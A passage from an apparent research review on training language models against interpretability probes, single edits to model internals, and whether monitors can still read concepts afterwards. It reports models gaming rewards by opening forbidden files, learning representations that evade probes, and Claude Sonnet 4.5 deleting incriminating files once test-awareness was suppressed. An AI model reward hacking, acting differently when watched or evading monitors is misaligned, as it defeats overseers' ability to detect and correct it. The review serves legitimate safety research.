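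Updating the probe after every step corrects for such a shift, so the shift has no lasting benefit. The updated probes eventually pointed up to about 90° away from the original one. Without this easy way to evade the probe, training changed the models' answers.

#### What the models did instead of refusing

The models rarely learned to refuse. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of answers from the selected versions trained with continuously updated probes. Instead, the models often reinterpreted a harmful request as a harmless one. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model said a "bomb" can be an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers looked like compliance but contained only placeholders or code that did nothing. Many answers, particularly from Mistral, broke down into repetition.

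This follows from the objective, which penalised harmful-looking activations without specifying what a good answer would be. Answering a dangerous question with an unrelated recipe is safe but doesn't help the user. Similarly, if a probe penalised every sign of cheating by the coding model, and honest work on a hard task wasn't rewarded, the model might stop cheating but still write code that doesn't work.

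The change was also fragile under further fine-tuning. Libon and colleagues took the Llama model trained against 16 probes and fine-tuned it on 400 ordinary, harmless conversations, which raised its harmfulness score from 0.09 to 0.83. The same fine-tuning raised the score of the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had conventional safety training, only from 0.11 to 0.12. So the probe-trained model could still give harmful answers, and a little unrelated training brought them back. However, an attack that removes the internal direction linked to refusal barely affected the models trained with continuously updated probes, probably because they had never relied on refusing.

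#### Honesty under pressure

In the honesty experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B, which reasons before it answers, for 30 updates. They tested it with MASK, a benchmark that elicits a model's beliefs and then pressures it to say something else. The share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with one linear probe, to 70% with 16 nonlinear probes, and to 75% with a set of linear probes.

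The answers stayed coherent this time. When asked for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers and suppressed records, while the trained model responded that the fossil evidence is overwhelming. Training may have produced honest answers more easily than polite refusals because a model under pressure to lie has an obvious better answer, which is to state what it believes.

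#### Whether a fresh probe still worked

After training a model against continuously updated probes, Libon and colleagues fitted new linear probes. At the best layer, the new probes had an AUROC of 0.85–0.90 for harmfulness (0.88–0.89 before training) and 0.98–0.99 for dishonesty (0.99 before training). In the bomb example, a new probe still gave its highest scores to the word "bomb", although the model was writing about cooking.

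The honesty figures look better than they are because they come from the same kind of data that the researchers used to fit the probes. On MASK, the same kind of probe had an AUROC of 0.73 for the original model and 0.69–0.72 after training. The drop is small, but the probe had less performance to lose because it was never very good at detecting the lies that MASK measures.

### Five levels of monitoring

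Libon and colleagues show that a new probe can work after training, which doesn't mean that the old one does. Developers who keep using the probe they had before training could get reassuring scores from a model that is still misbehaving. Fel and colleagues therefore define five levels of monitoring, according to how much of the original monitor has to change before it can read the concept again:

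| Level | Monitor |
|---|---|
| 1 | The original linear probe, unchanged |
| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer |
| 3 | A new nonlinear probe at the same layer |
| 4 | A new probe at a different layer |
| 5 | A different model that reads the input or output |

Success at level 5 does not show whether the concept is readable inside the trained model, because the second model may recognise it from the text alone.

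The levels help distinguish three changes in the model. If the concept has moved to a new direction in the activations, the original probe loses accuracy but a new linear probe detects it. If the concept survives only in a nonlinear form, the original and new linear probes both fail at that layer, but a nonlinear probe succeeds. A level 4 monitor might also succeed, because a later layer may convert the concept back into a linear form. If the concept has disappeared from the layer, even a new nonlinear probe fails there. The model may have stopped using the concept or may be handling it elsewhere in the network.

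If the coding model's representation of cheating has moved, the developers need a new probe. If it has disappeared from the layer they were watching, they can't tell from that layer whether the model has stopped cheating. Fel and colleagues don't think their list of possibilities is complete, since a model could also spread a concept over many tokens or layers.

Every level that involves a new probe requires someone to collect labelled examples and fit the probe again. Labelling is easy for harmful text, because people can recognise it. For deception, the developers may have no reliable way to tell which of the trained model's answers are lies, so they may be unable to recover the concept even if it is recoverable in principle.

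The tests were also easier than real monitoring because both teams mostly ran existing text, such as a public collection of harmful and harmless answers, through the trained model and read its activations. This shows whether the model still distinguishes known examples, but not whether a probe would catch a new kind of misbehaviour that the model learned during training. Wong and colleagues' models first got past their monitor by learning misbehaviour of this kind.

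### The same signal with and without gradients

Fel and colleagues tested the effect of the second term more directly, first on reward hacking. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on a puzzle in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range for the target. The exact number was in a file that the model was instructed not to open. The model could also use a permitted shortcut, because the target was always the lowest number in the range.

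Without a penalty, the model went from opening the file in about 15% of attempts to opening it in 100% within ten updates. The researchers then subtracted an internal score for prohibited behaviour from the reward. They tried this with and without passing gradients through the score, and with the score read from a separate frozen model. Every version nearly eliminated the cheating, and the models solved 96–98% of the puzzles honestly by the end.

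So the models' behaviour did not show which of them had made the probe less accurate. The researchers therefore measured the original probe's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on prohibited and permitted actions (0.5 is chance). When training passed gradients through the probe, balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57 after 150 updates. In the other versions it was still 0.87–0.90. A new linear probe reached 0.97–0.98 in every case.

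Balanced accuracy depends on a threshold, so a uniform shift in the activations could explain part of this drop. The direction that best identified the prohibited action also rotated furthest in the model trained with gradients through the probe.

The models trained with a penalty rarely opened a forbidden file on a task they had not practised. The task was chess puzzles, and the file contained the best move. The original model opened it in 30% of attempts, the model trained on number puzzles without a penalty in 99%, and the models trained with a penalty in at most 0.4%. The permitted shortcut probably helped in training, since a model could still earn full reward without using the forbidden file.

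#### Harmful answers

In their harmfulness experiments, Fel and colleagues used the same two models, data and penalty for drift as Libon and colleagues. They reproduced the earlier result that training with gradients through a frozen probe left the models rather harmful, while training through an updated probe did not. They compared this with rewards based on a difference-of-means direction, which is the average activation for harmful answers minus the average for harmless ones. No gradients passed through these rewards. In one version, they recomputed the direction after every update. In another, they kept it fixed and applied it to the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, as Prasad and colleagues had done with their probes.

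For each method, they chose the least harmful version of the model that kept 95% of its general capability and answered at least 80% of a set of safe prompts that sound dangerous. The results for Mistral were:

| Training signal | Harmfulness | Safe prompts answered | AUROC of original probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Updated probe, with gradients | 0.16 | 98% | 0.64 |
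| Updated direction, no gradients | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |
| Fixed direction on a frozen copy, no gradients | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |

On Llama, harmfulness was 0.19 for the updated probe and 0.01 for the fixed direction. The original probe's AUROC was 0.52 and 0.85.

The better safety scores came with more refusals, and Mistral's 80% is the lowest that the selection rule allowed. When the researchers trained with gradients for the full 50 updates, harmfulness fell to 0.05–0.07, but the models answered only 36–52% of the safe prompts. Libon and colleagues had found refusals on at most 6% of such prompts, but they tested versions of the models chosen by a different rule, and they counted refusals, which might not include garbled or irrelevant answers.

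#### What damaged the original probe

After 50 updates that passed gradients through a probe, the original probe's AUROC had fallen from 0.87 to 0.58–0.64, whether the researchers had frozen the probe used for training or kept refitting it. When they used the same probe as a reward, without passing gradients through it, the original probe kept an AUROC of 0.84–0.86.

They also added a direct gradient through the model's own activations to a method that had none. The original probe's AUROC fell by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74. Since nothing else changed, this is the clearest evidence that this second term damages the probe. They ran each harmfulness setting only once, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain.

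Longer training damaged the original probe further. After 400 updates on Mistral, its AUROC was 0.30, which is worse than chance and means it usually ranked harmful answers as safer than harmless ones. New linear probes still reached 0.83–0.87 at layers throughout the network. Nonlinear probes added only 0.02–0.04, about the same as for a model trained without the penalty, so the information had moved but was still linearly readable.

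The original probe still had an AUROC of 0.85 after 400 updates with the fixed direction on a frozen copy, but the model's behaviour had deteriorated in another way. It answered harmful prompts with long moral lectures or strings of refusals, and it answered only 40% of the safe prompts. The frozen copy protected the probe from changes in the activations, but the model could still earn reward by writing undesirable text.

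#### Why a direction can rotate while the probe still works

The fixed-direction reward preserved the original probe even though the difference between harmful and harmless activations had rotated by about 50° on Mistral. This is possible because the direction in which a concept changes the activations usually differs from the direction that best detects it.

Write *v* for the difference of means and Σ for the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much they vary in each direction and how those variations are related. The best linear probe under a standard least-squares measure points along

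*w* ∝ Σ⁻¹*v*

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which the activations vary for unrelated reasons. A probe can therefore rely on a low-variance direction, where a small difference between the groups is easy to detect, even if most of the difference lies in other directions. The difference can then rotate considerably without changing its component along the low-variance direction.

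This also affects which direction makes a good training signal. Fel and colleagues tested their models by starting each answer with a few compliant words. On this test, using the difference of means as the reward reduced harmfulness to 0.02–0.04, while refitted linear probes on the frozen copy left it above 0.3. A direction's accuracy as a detector is a poor guide to how well it works in training, because a penalty works best on the part of the activations that the model uses to produce the behaviour.

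### Penalising what a model relies on

In all of these experiments, training penalised a model for expressing a concept. But developers often want a model to recognise something without acting on it. A model needs to recognise harmful requests to refuse them, and a coding model that understands what cheating is can warn a user about it.

Fel and colleagues therefore also tried a penalty on reliance, which measures how much the model's output would change if the concept changed. Write *f*(*h*) for a score that the later layers compute from the activations *h*, and *v* for a concept's direction, scaled to length one. The simplest version penalises the square of

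*v* · ∇ₕ*f*(*h*)

where ∇ₕ is the gradient with respect to the activations. If the output doesn't depend on the concept, the penalty is zero, however clearly the activations represent it. Another version multiplies this quantity by *v* · *h*, the amount of the concept that is present. The model can then lower the penalty in two ways, by using the concept less or by representing less of it.

The researchers tested this on a vision model that learned to tell land birds from water birds. In the training pictures, every land bird appeared on land and every water bird on water, so the model could classify the birds by looking at the background. They recalculated the direction representing the background every 100 updates as the model changed. Accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7%.

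With some versions of the penalty, the background was still perfectly readable at the last layer using the original direction. With the most accurate versions, even a nonlinear probe could not read it there. Losing this information is harmless in a bird classifier, but a language model that no longer represented deception would be harder to monitor and might also be worse at recognising deception by others.

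The method also worked on sycophancy, the tendency to give in when a user disagrees. Preference training had made an open model, OLMo 3 7B, more sycophantic, even though fewer than 1% of the training examples looked sycophantic and removing suspicious ones hardly helped. A penalty on reliance kept sycophancy close to its earlier level and preserved nearly all the improvement on other tasks. The AUROC of the original direction fell only from 0.981 to 0.931, and a new linear probe separated the test replies perfectly. The test was easy because the replies used stock phrases such as "I stand corrected" or "I stand by my answer".

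### Whether refitting makes a model unreadable

Several of these methods refit their probe during training, a practice that particularly worried Neel Nanda in February 2026. He thought that someone who trained against a frozen probe could probably fit another afterwards. But if developers retrained the probe every 100 steps or so, the model would be trained against a series of new probes, and its representations might become hard for any probe to read. Nanda also thought refitting would probably make the training more effective, which would give developers a reason to do it.

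A commenter asked why repeatedly refitting the probe should increase the risk. If a model has already moved a concept to a new direction and a new linear probe has found it, the same thing will presumably happen again. Nanda replied that repeated refitting puts much more optimisation pressure on whether the model can be probed at all.

Libon and colleagues confirmed that refitting the probe makes training more effective, at least for harmfulness. Contrary to Nanda's expectation, linear probes still worked after 50 updates with a refit after each one. The only warning sign was that some later layers became harder to read when they fitted the probe from scratch every time. Fifty updates is a short run, though, and they leave open what stronger optimisation would do.

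In longer runs by Fel and colleagues, new linear probes still detected harmfulness after 400 updates of training against a probe that the researchers refitted after each update. In the sycophancy experiment, they recalculated the direction every ten updates during a run of 975 updates, and a linear probe could still detect sycophancy. The sycophancy result is weaker evidence about Nanda's worry, because penalizing a model's reliance on a concept doesn't require the model to remove it.

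When gradients passed through the probe, the original probe failed whether the probe used in training was frozen or refitted. When the researchers recomputed a direction after every update without passing gradients through it, the original probe kept working. Gradients therefore probably explain why old probes fail, and refitting does not.

The success of the fixed direction on a frozen copy is harder to interpret because the method made three changes at once to Libon and colleagues' approach. It used a different direction, removed the gradients and took the measurement on another model. On Mistral, though, an updated direction read on the changing model did about equally well, so freezing was not essential to the better results over 50 updates.

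A simulation by Fel and colleagues gives Nanda some support. They trained a small network on a task that it could do better by using a forbidden feature. At regular intervals, they found the direction that carried the feature and removed it. With at least 20 updates between removals, a linear probe could explain 90–93% of the variation in the feature. With ten or fewer, it could explain at most 1.4%, while a nonlinear probe still explained 99%. The network was still using the feature, so finding and removing the direction this often had produced almost exactly the situation Nanda described, except that the nonlinear probe could still detect the feature.

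This was one run of a toy network, and removing a direction completely is harsher than penalising it. Training also strongly favoured keeping the feature, because the network's accuracy depended on it. In the harmfulness experiments, nothing rewarded the model for harmful answers. A coding model that earns reward by cheating is closer to the toy network in this respect, particularly on problems it can't solve honestly. Nobody has yet tested this case in a language model by frequently refitting a probe, passing gradients through it, and rewarding misbehaviour that the model can't easily replace with better behaviour.

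Five updates moved the harmful examples across the boundary of Libon and colleagues' frozen probe, which may be the most useful result for judging a single edit. Developers who edit a model by moving its activations against a probe's direction can make the same shift in one step. Stopping after that step prevents the longer decline that Fel and colleagues observed. But as with capped activations, the probe's lower reading wouldn't show that the model's behaviour had changed.

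## Experiments with single edits to a model's internals

Researchers have tried single edits on agents that play simple games and on language models, and have mostly judged the edits by how the model behaved afterwards. In several cases one small change redirected the model's behaviour, but part of the old behaviour often remained or came back.

### How to make a single edit

Most edits start with a difference of means *v*, the average activations on examples that involve a concept minus the average on examples that don't. Dividing *v* by its length gives a direction *d* of length one. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, describe two common ways to use it. An offset adds or subtracts a fixed amount of *d*, whatever the activations are. A projection measures how far the activations *h* extend along *d* and removes exactly that much:

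*h*′ = *h* − (*d* · *h*) *d*

Suppose the coding model's activations at some layer were only two numbers, averaging (4, 5) when it cheated and (1, 1) when it was honest. Dividing the difference, (3, 4), by its length, 5, gives *d* = (0.6, 0.8). If the activations in a new run are (5, 5), they extend 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 along *d*.

- An offset that subtracts the whole difference gives (5, 5) − (3, 4) = (2, 1). This extends 2 along *d*, close to the honest average of 1.4.
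- A projection gives (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which extends 0 along *d*.

Both edits also change honest runs. The offset moves the honest average from (1, 1) to (−2, −3), far from anything in the original examples. A refitted probe could still separate the two groups, as it could after any uniform shift. The projection moves both averages to the same point, (0.16, −0.12), so a probe can no longer use the difference between them.

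Developers can also build a projection into the weights. Many of a model's weight matrices add their output to a running total that later layers read. If *W* is one of these matrices, the edited version is

*W*′ = *W* − *a* *d* *d*ᵀ *W*

With *a* = 1, the edited matrix's output has no component along *d*. In the example, the edit multiplies the output by a matrix with rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36), which turns (5, 5) into (0.8, −0.6) as before. A value of *a* between 0 and 1 weakens the concept without removing it, and changing the minus sign to a plus strengthens it.

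Contrastive weight steering edits the weights directly. Researchers fine-tune one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, subtract one set of weight changes from the other, and then add the difference to the original model's weights or subtract it from them.

A difference of means is easy to compute but often gives a fairly weak edit. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares it with steering methods that learn from examples, using a set of personality traits. At the same level of coherence, the difference of means scored 46–75 for how strongly three small models showed the traits, while the best learned method scored 87–99. The edit's effect also depends heavily on the layer and strength researchers choose, and one vector can change several attributes at once, as *VSPO* (2026) notes. So an edit may fail because the direction was poor, even if the model represents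 the concept.

### A maze agent with an editable goal

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues located a goal inside a trained network and changed it by hand. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the network, which has 3.5 million weights, to move through mazes to reach a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

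Three distances in the maze, such as how far the cheese was from the point where the two routes split, predicted the agent's choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". Mini and colleagues concluded that the network had more than one goal and that the situation affected which one it pursued.

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers. The researchers looked through these grids and found 11 whose high values marked the position of the cheese. To test whether these 11 affected behaviour, they replaced their values with those from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the split changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

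They then set one number in one grid to 5.5. Without any retraining, the agent often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This is a small working example of what Wentworth proposed, although the researchers didn't need to find a search process.

The edits gave only partial control. The agent was easier to redirect to places near its usual route to the corner, and it sometimes ignored the edit, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese. The researchers scored each edit by how likely the agent was to take the path to the chosen square, averaged over all squares. In 13-by-13 mazes, editing one grid scored 0.647 and editing all 11 scored 0.695. Moving the real cheese worked better than either, which suggests that the network also tracked the cheese in ways the researchers had not found.

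Mini and colleagues also made a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner attracted the agent to that corner, but subtracting it did not repel the agent.

Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the maze. The edit may therefore have changed how the network represented the maze without changing its tendency to seek cheese. This difference would be serious for the coding model, because if an edit only stops it from detecting that it could delete a test, it may cheat again as soon as it detects the opportunity some other way.

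### Searches for goals in other agents

The maze agent might simply react to where the cheese seems to be. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides better evidence of planning, from an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto target squares. The agent had no built-in planner. The researchers used probes to find plans in its activations and showed that changing those plans changed its moves. Its learned algorithm strongly resembled a search that works from both ends of a problem at once.

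This partly answers Rohin Shah's doubt about whether training produces anything like search, at least for a small network and a game that rewards planning. It doesn't show that developers could give the search a new goal, because Sokoban has only one.

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent?* describes a direct attempt to test Wentworth's idea in a more open-ended game. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million weights. It played Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, and earned rewards for gathering materials, making tools and fighting monsters. The researcher fitted probes to predict what the agent would collect, make or achieve next.

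The probes were accurate, but no more so than probes given only the state of the game. An agent that has no wood and is standing next to a tree will probably collect wood, and a probe can predict this without detecting a goal. Steering along the probes' directions did not make the agent pursue a different goal.

Editing the weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as one given only for killing cows, and then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original to do as well as the retrained copy. When the researcher copied the weights for two goals, the agent mostly pursued both.

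The researcher interprets these weights as reflexes tied to particular goals. Strengthening the reflex for coal makes the agent gather more coal, but doesn't give it a general ability to plan towards whatever goal a developer specifies. The method also requires a training run with a suitable reward for each goal, even though the main reason to edit goals was to avoid relying on rewards. The researcher suggests that agents built on language models might be easier to redirect because their training text covers almost any goal a developer might want.

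Developers can edit an agent's goal more easily when they design the agent to take the goal as an input, because they know where to find it. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), researchers gave one patch of a room the same internal representation as the goal. The agent often detoured into the patch, even in runs where it later reached the real goal. It was drawn to anything whose representation resembled the goal's, so an edit to such an agent would have to be precise.

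Research on language model agents has so far mostly read the models' beliefs. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) decoded maps of a simple grid world from the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. These maps could then be used to judge whether the model's moves made sense given the map it seemed to have. This helps distinguish a mistaken belief from a different goal, but it doesn't change either.

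### Traits and preferences in language models

Researchers have had more success with broad character traits. A persona vector is a difference of means for a trait such as sycophancy or hallucination. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an automated procedure can extract one from a written description of the trait. Developers can then track the trait by measuring how far the model's activations extend along the vector, or suppress it by subtracting the vector from the activations as the model runs.

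Single edits change some traits more than others. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), researchers made vectors for 53 traits in each of two open models. Adding a vector had little effect on traits the models already showed strongly, and the most effect on exaggerated or undesirable styles. In the smaller model, the five traits that responded most were hyperbole, impoliteness, rigid adherence to protocol, hallucination and enmeshment (a lack of emotional boundaries). These results come from adding traits, and the unevenness may differ when traits are removed.

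A model's preferences are closer to goals than its style is. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a vector that tracks which of two tasks a model prefers in its usual role as an assistant. The researchers pushed one task's activations along the vector and the other task's activations the opposite way. The model chose a given task about 5% or 95% of the time, depending on the direction of the push. This worked for all six personas they asked the model to adopt. Pushing only one task's activations had about half the effect.

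This resembles Byrnes's plan to attach a high value to a chosen concept, and it worked on a real language model. But in open-ended conversations, the same vector seemed to strengthen whatever the current persona favoured, making an evil persona more evil and a contrarian persona more contrarian. To give the coding model a lasting preference for honest work, developers would need an edit that keeps the model's preferences the same whichever persona it adopts.

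### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Developers can also use an edit as a test and then discard the edited model. Anthropic did this in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had behaved well in tests for misconduct but often wrote that it thought it was being tested. If the model behaved well only because it suspected a test, its good results would be weak evidence of how it would behave in real use.

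Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports an experiment with 14 vectors that seemed related to the model's suspicion that a scenario was fake. Ten came from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features that people can often interpret, such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four were differences between the activations for paired prompts, such as one in which a scenario was described as fictional and one in which it was described as real. Researchers steered the model against each vector at every token.

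One set of tests used 100 artificial scenarios that gave the model a chance to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. Without steering, the model mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time and never took a misaligned action. Steering against any of the 14 vectors made it mention tests significantly less often. The most effective vectors raised the rate of misaligned actions to 8–9%, but most vectors produced rates between 0% and 5%.

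Any strong disturbance might have made the model behave worse, so the researchers also steered along ten random features. This caused a smaller drop in mentions of testing and no misaligned actions, which makes general damage a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out in individual cases. In one scenario, the edited model completed some routine tasks and then deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic notes that the edit may have weakened the model's reasoning somewhat.

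The effect varied between tests. Misaligned actions rose from zero to a few percent in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but stayed at zero in a test involving financial crime. The effect was stronger in an earlier version of the model. On the 100 scenarios, the edited final model still did no worse than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved about 11% of the time. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests and that the model had also improved in other ways.

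The vectors might represent both suspicion of a test and a tendency to behave ethically, in which case suppressing them would reduce both. Anthropic considers this unlikely because the paired prompts didn't mention good or bad behaviour, but can't rule it out. Recognising a test might also lead the model to apply its principles without any strategic deception.

The need for such experiments has grown. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour were still modest.

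Steering tests would be less reliable if a model could tell that someone had altered its activations, because the alteration would be further evidence that it was being tested. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic studied this in 2025 by adding a concept's vector to a model's activations and asking whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It almost never reported an injected thought when there was none. Lindsey told the models that injection was possible, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would notice an edit while doing another task.

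### What a removed concept leaves behind

Some information about a concept may remain even after an edit completely removes the concept's direction. Fel and colleagues found this in their bird classifier, which could rely on each picture's background. In one version, they applied LEACE at the model's ninth layer. LEACE erases a concept by making the average activations with and without it equal.

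At that layer, the original direction's AUROC for detecting the background fell to 0.44, and a refitted linear probe reached only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98. Two layers later, both linear detectors worked again.

In the two-dimensional example, honest and cheating runs have the same average after the projection. Suppose the honest runs all lie close to that average, while half the cheating runs lie three units to one side and half three units to the other. A linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5, because it ranks half the cheating runs above the honest runs and half below. A probe that measures distance from the average separates the two groups perfectly.

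The network can compute that distance too. One unit in the next layer can respond to deviations in one direction, and another to deviations in the opposite direction. The sum of their outputs is high for cheating and low for honesty, and a linear probe can read it. Later layers can therefore recover a concept even after an edit has hidden it from every linear probe at the edited layer.

In 2023, Tom McGrath and others at DeepMind switched off single attention layers in a language model and found that a later layer often compensated for part of the lost effect, which they called the Hydra effect. This happens while the model processes a single input, without any training after the edit. An edit at one layer of the coding model could be weaker than expected for the same reason, even if the developers chose the right direction.

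### What later training does to an edit

Most developers continue to train or adapt a model after changing it. Glass and colleagues tested whether edits to five open language models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, survive this further training or adaptation. They built two edits into the weights. One suppressed the direction linked to refusing harmful requests, and the other strengthened the direction linked to short answers.

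The first edit reduced the average refusal rate on harmful prompts from 90% to 6%. The researchers then fine-tuned the edited models for 1,024 updates on a general dataset in which only about 0.1% of the examples were refusals, and the refusal rate rose to 61%. One model, SOLAR-10.7B, then refused about as often as it had before the edit.

To check whether training had reversed the edit, Glass and colleagues measured how strongly the weights wrote along the edited direction *d*:

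ρ = (strength after training − strength after edit) / (strength before edit − strength after edit)

A value of 0 means the edit is intact, and 1 means training has restored the original strength. The average was 0.004, so training left the edit almost untouched even though it brought back much of the behaviour, probably by using other routes the models already had.

This result shows that checking an edit with the tool that guided it can mislead. Developers who looked only at the edited direction would have concluded that the edit had held. However, the models learned from a few refusals in the fine-tuning data, not from any reward for evading a detector.

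Other combinations lasted better. After about 420 updates of reinforcement learning from human feedback on different data, refusals were still at 7%. The edit for brevity shortened answers from an average of 108 tokens to 61, and they still averaged 69 after the same supervised fine-tuning. However, the effect disappeared in one model and mostly disappeared in another. The fine-tuning data had relatively few examples that directly discouraged short answers. How long an edit lasts seems to depend on how strongly later training favours the old behaviour. For the coding model, more reinforcement learning with the same flawed tests would favour cheating far more strongly than a handful of examples would.

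McGrath, now at Goodfire, makes a related argument about removing a direction from every training update in the company's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026). He imagines training a model on mathematics explained in the voice of a pirate. Developers who want only the mathematics might delete the pirate direction from each update. He argues that this eventually fails because training still rewards talking like a pirate, so the model learns another way to represent it. The essay gives no measurements for this example, but Fel and colleagues saw this happen in their bird classifier. When they penalised its use of one fixed background direction, information about the background moved to another direction.

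Fel and colleagues also analysed this movement in a simplified linear network, where the removed concept reappears at a rate proportional to how closely it matches the network's remaining errors on its task. The rate falls to zero once training has converged. This implies that an edit should last if developers stop training, or if the removed concept would no longer help with the task they train on.

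#### Removing a concept while the model learns

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, relies on the model having another way to learn its task. As *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) explains, developers first fine-tune the model normally and compare its activations before and after. They pick out the directions that correspond to the unwanted concept, then fine-tune the original model again while removing those directions from its activations:

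*h* ← *h* − *QQ*ᵀ*h*

The columns of *Q* are the unwanted directions. The developers remove these directions during training and stop when they deploy the model. They want the model to learn the task without the concept, so that it has no reason to use the concept later.

Casademunt and colleagues tested this on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on something harmful, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Their method reduced misaligned answers about tenfold. A model can learn to write insecure code without becoming malicious in general, so it had another way to fit the training data. In the pirate example, the model has no such alternative because the training text itself is in the pirate's voice. The coding model would be in a similar position on problems it can pass only by cheating.

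An available alternative may not be enough if training continues for long. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad advice about subjects such as finance, which also made it misaligned on other subjects. To find features that could cause this change, they looked for ones that made the original model misbehave when steered one way and made the misaligned model behave better when steered the other way. They then penalised the model during fine-tuning whenever these features moved further in the harmful direction than in the original model.

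Ustaomeroglu and Qu's method reduced misalignment outside the training subject by 93% on average across six subjects. The models still learned to give the bad advice almost as well as they did without it, and incoherent answers increased by 2.7 percentage points. But the misalignment came back when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for much longer, and their evidence suggests it returned through other features or layers.

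Another approach, called preventative steering, is to add the unwanted direction during training and remove it afterwards. Because the steering already supplies the trait, training is less likely to build it into the weights. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) calls the general strategy "explaining away", because something other than a change in the model accounts for the unwanted part of the reward. Fel and colleagues tried preventative steering on the preference training that had made OLMo 3 7B more sycophantic. It worked moderately well, but changing the rewards did little more than lowering the learning rate would have done.

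All of these methods act throughout a training run, so they are evidence about how to keep an edit from being undone, not examples of single edits.

### Telling an incomplete edit from learned hiding

If the coding model still cheats after an edit and its probe reports nothing, the developers need to know why. Some of the mechanism for cheating may have been outside the part they edited. Later training may have restored the behaviour, or it may have favoured cheating that the probe misses. These problems appear at different times:

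| Problem | When it appears | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The edit missed part of the mechanism | As soon as developers make the edit | The maze agent's other ways of tracking cheese |
| Ordinary training restored the behaviour | After more training, even without a detector | Refusals that returned while the weight edit stayed intact |
| Training taught the model to evade a detector | After training that uses the detector's output | Cheating code without the comments that gave it away |

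Developers can separate the first problem from the others by testing the model immediately after the edit, before any further training. Any cheating they find then was not learned in response to the edit. To distinguish the other two, they could give two copies of the edited model the same further training, except that only one copy's training uses the detector's output. If undetected cheating grows only in that copy, training on the detector's output is the likely cause.

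Fel and colleagues' erasure of the background is hard to classify this way. They kept training the model with the erasure in place, and their analysis suggests that ordinary layers already carry some nonlinear information of this kind, which training can strengthen. So the edit was probably incomplete at first and became less complete with further training.

None of these experiments edits a goal once and then checks the result with a held-out detector. Mini and colleagues changed a goal but judged the result by where the agent went. Glass and colleagues counted refusals and examined the direction they had edited. Fel and colleagues compared several detectors after erasing a concept, but the concept was an image's background and the model was still being trained.

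Researchers could fill this gap by training a model to pursue a known goal. One team would edit the goal, and a second team would keep a detector the first had never seen, such as a nonlinear probe at a different layer. The second team would run the detector once, right after the edit, and compare its reading with the model's behaviour in new situations.

The first team would also have to limit how many versions of the edit it tried. Mini and colleagues tested a range of values on one maze before choosing 5.5, and Anthropic adjusted its steering strengths to get the largest effect without making the model incoherent. Both teams based these choices on the model's behaviour rather than a detector's reading, but each still selected the best of several attempts.

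## How many repeated edits bring selection pressure back

Suppose developers edit the coding model, find that the probe still flags it, and try again. They are no longer making a single edit, but they are not training against the probe either. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that interpretability could keep revealing problems after a model's behaviour has become too complex to judge. In the discussion below his post, a commenter described a spectrum of things developers might do when a detector finds a problem:

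1. Add the detector's output to the training loss.
2. Keep the detector out of training, but "hill climb" on it by choosing whichever models score best.
3. Work out what went wrong inside the model and change the training to fix the cause.
4. Stop AI development altogether, try a new approach years later, and repeat until the detector stays silent.

The commenter thinks that each response creates less pressure towards obfuscation than the one before, but all create some. Even people who abandoned AI for years would eventually keep an approach because the detector had passed it. The commenter accepts this, because a detector is pointless if nobody acts on it, and sees the outcome as a race between pressure towards alignment and pressure towards obfuscation.

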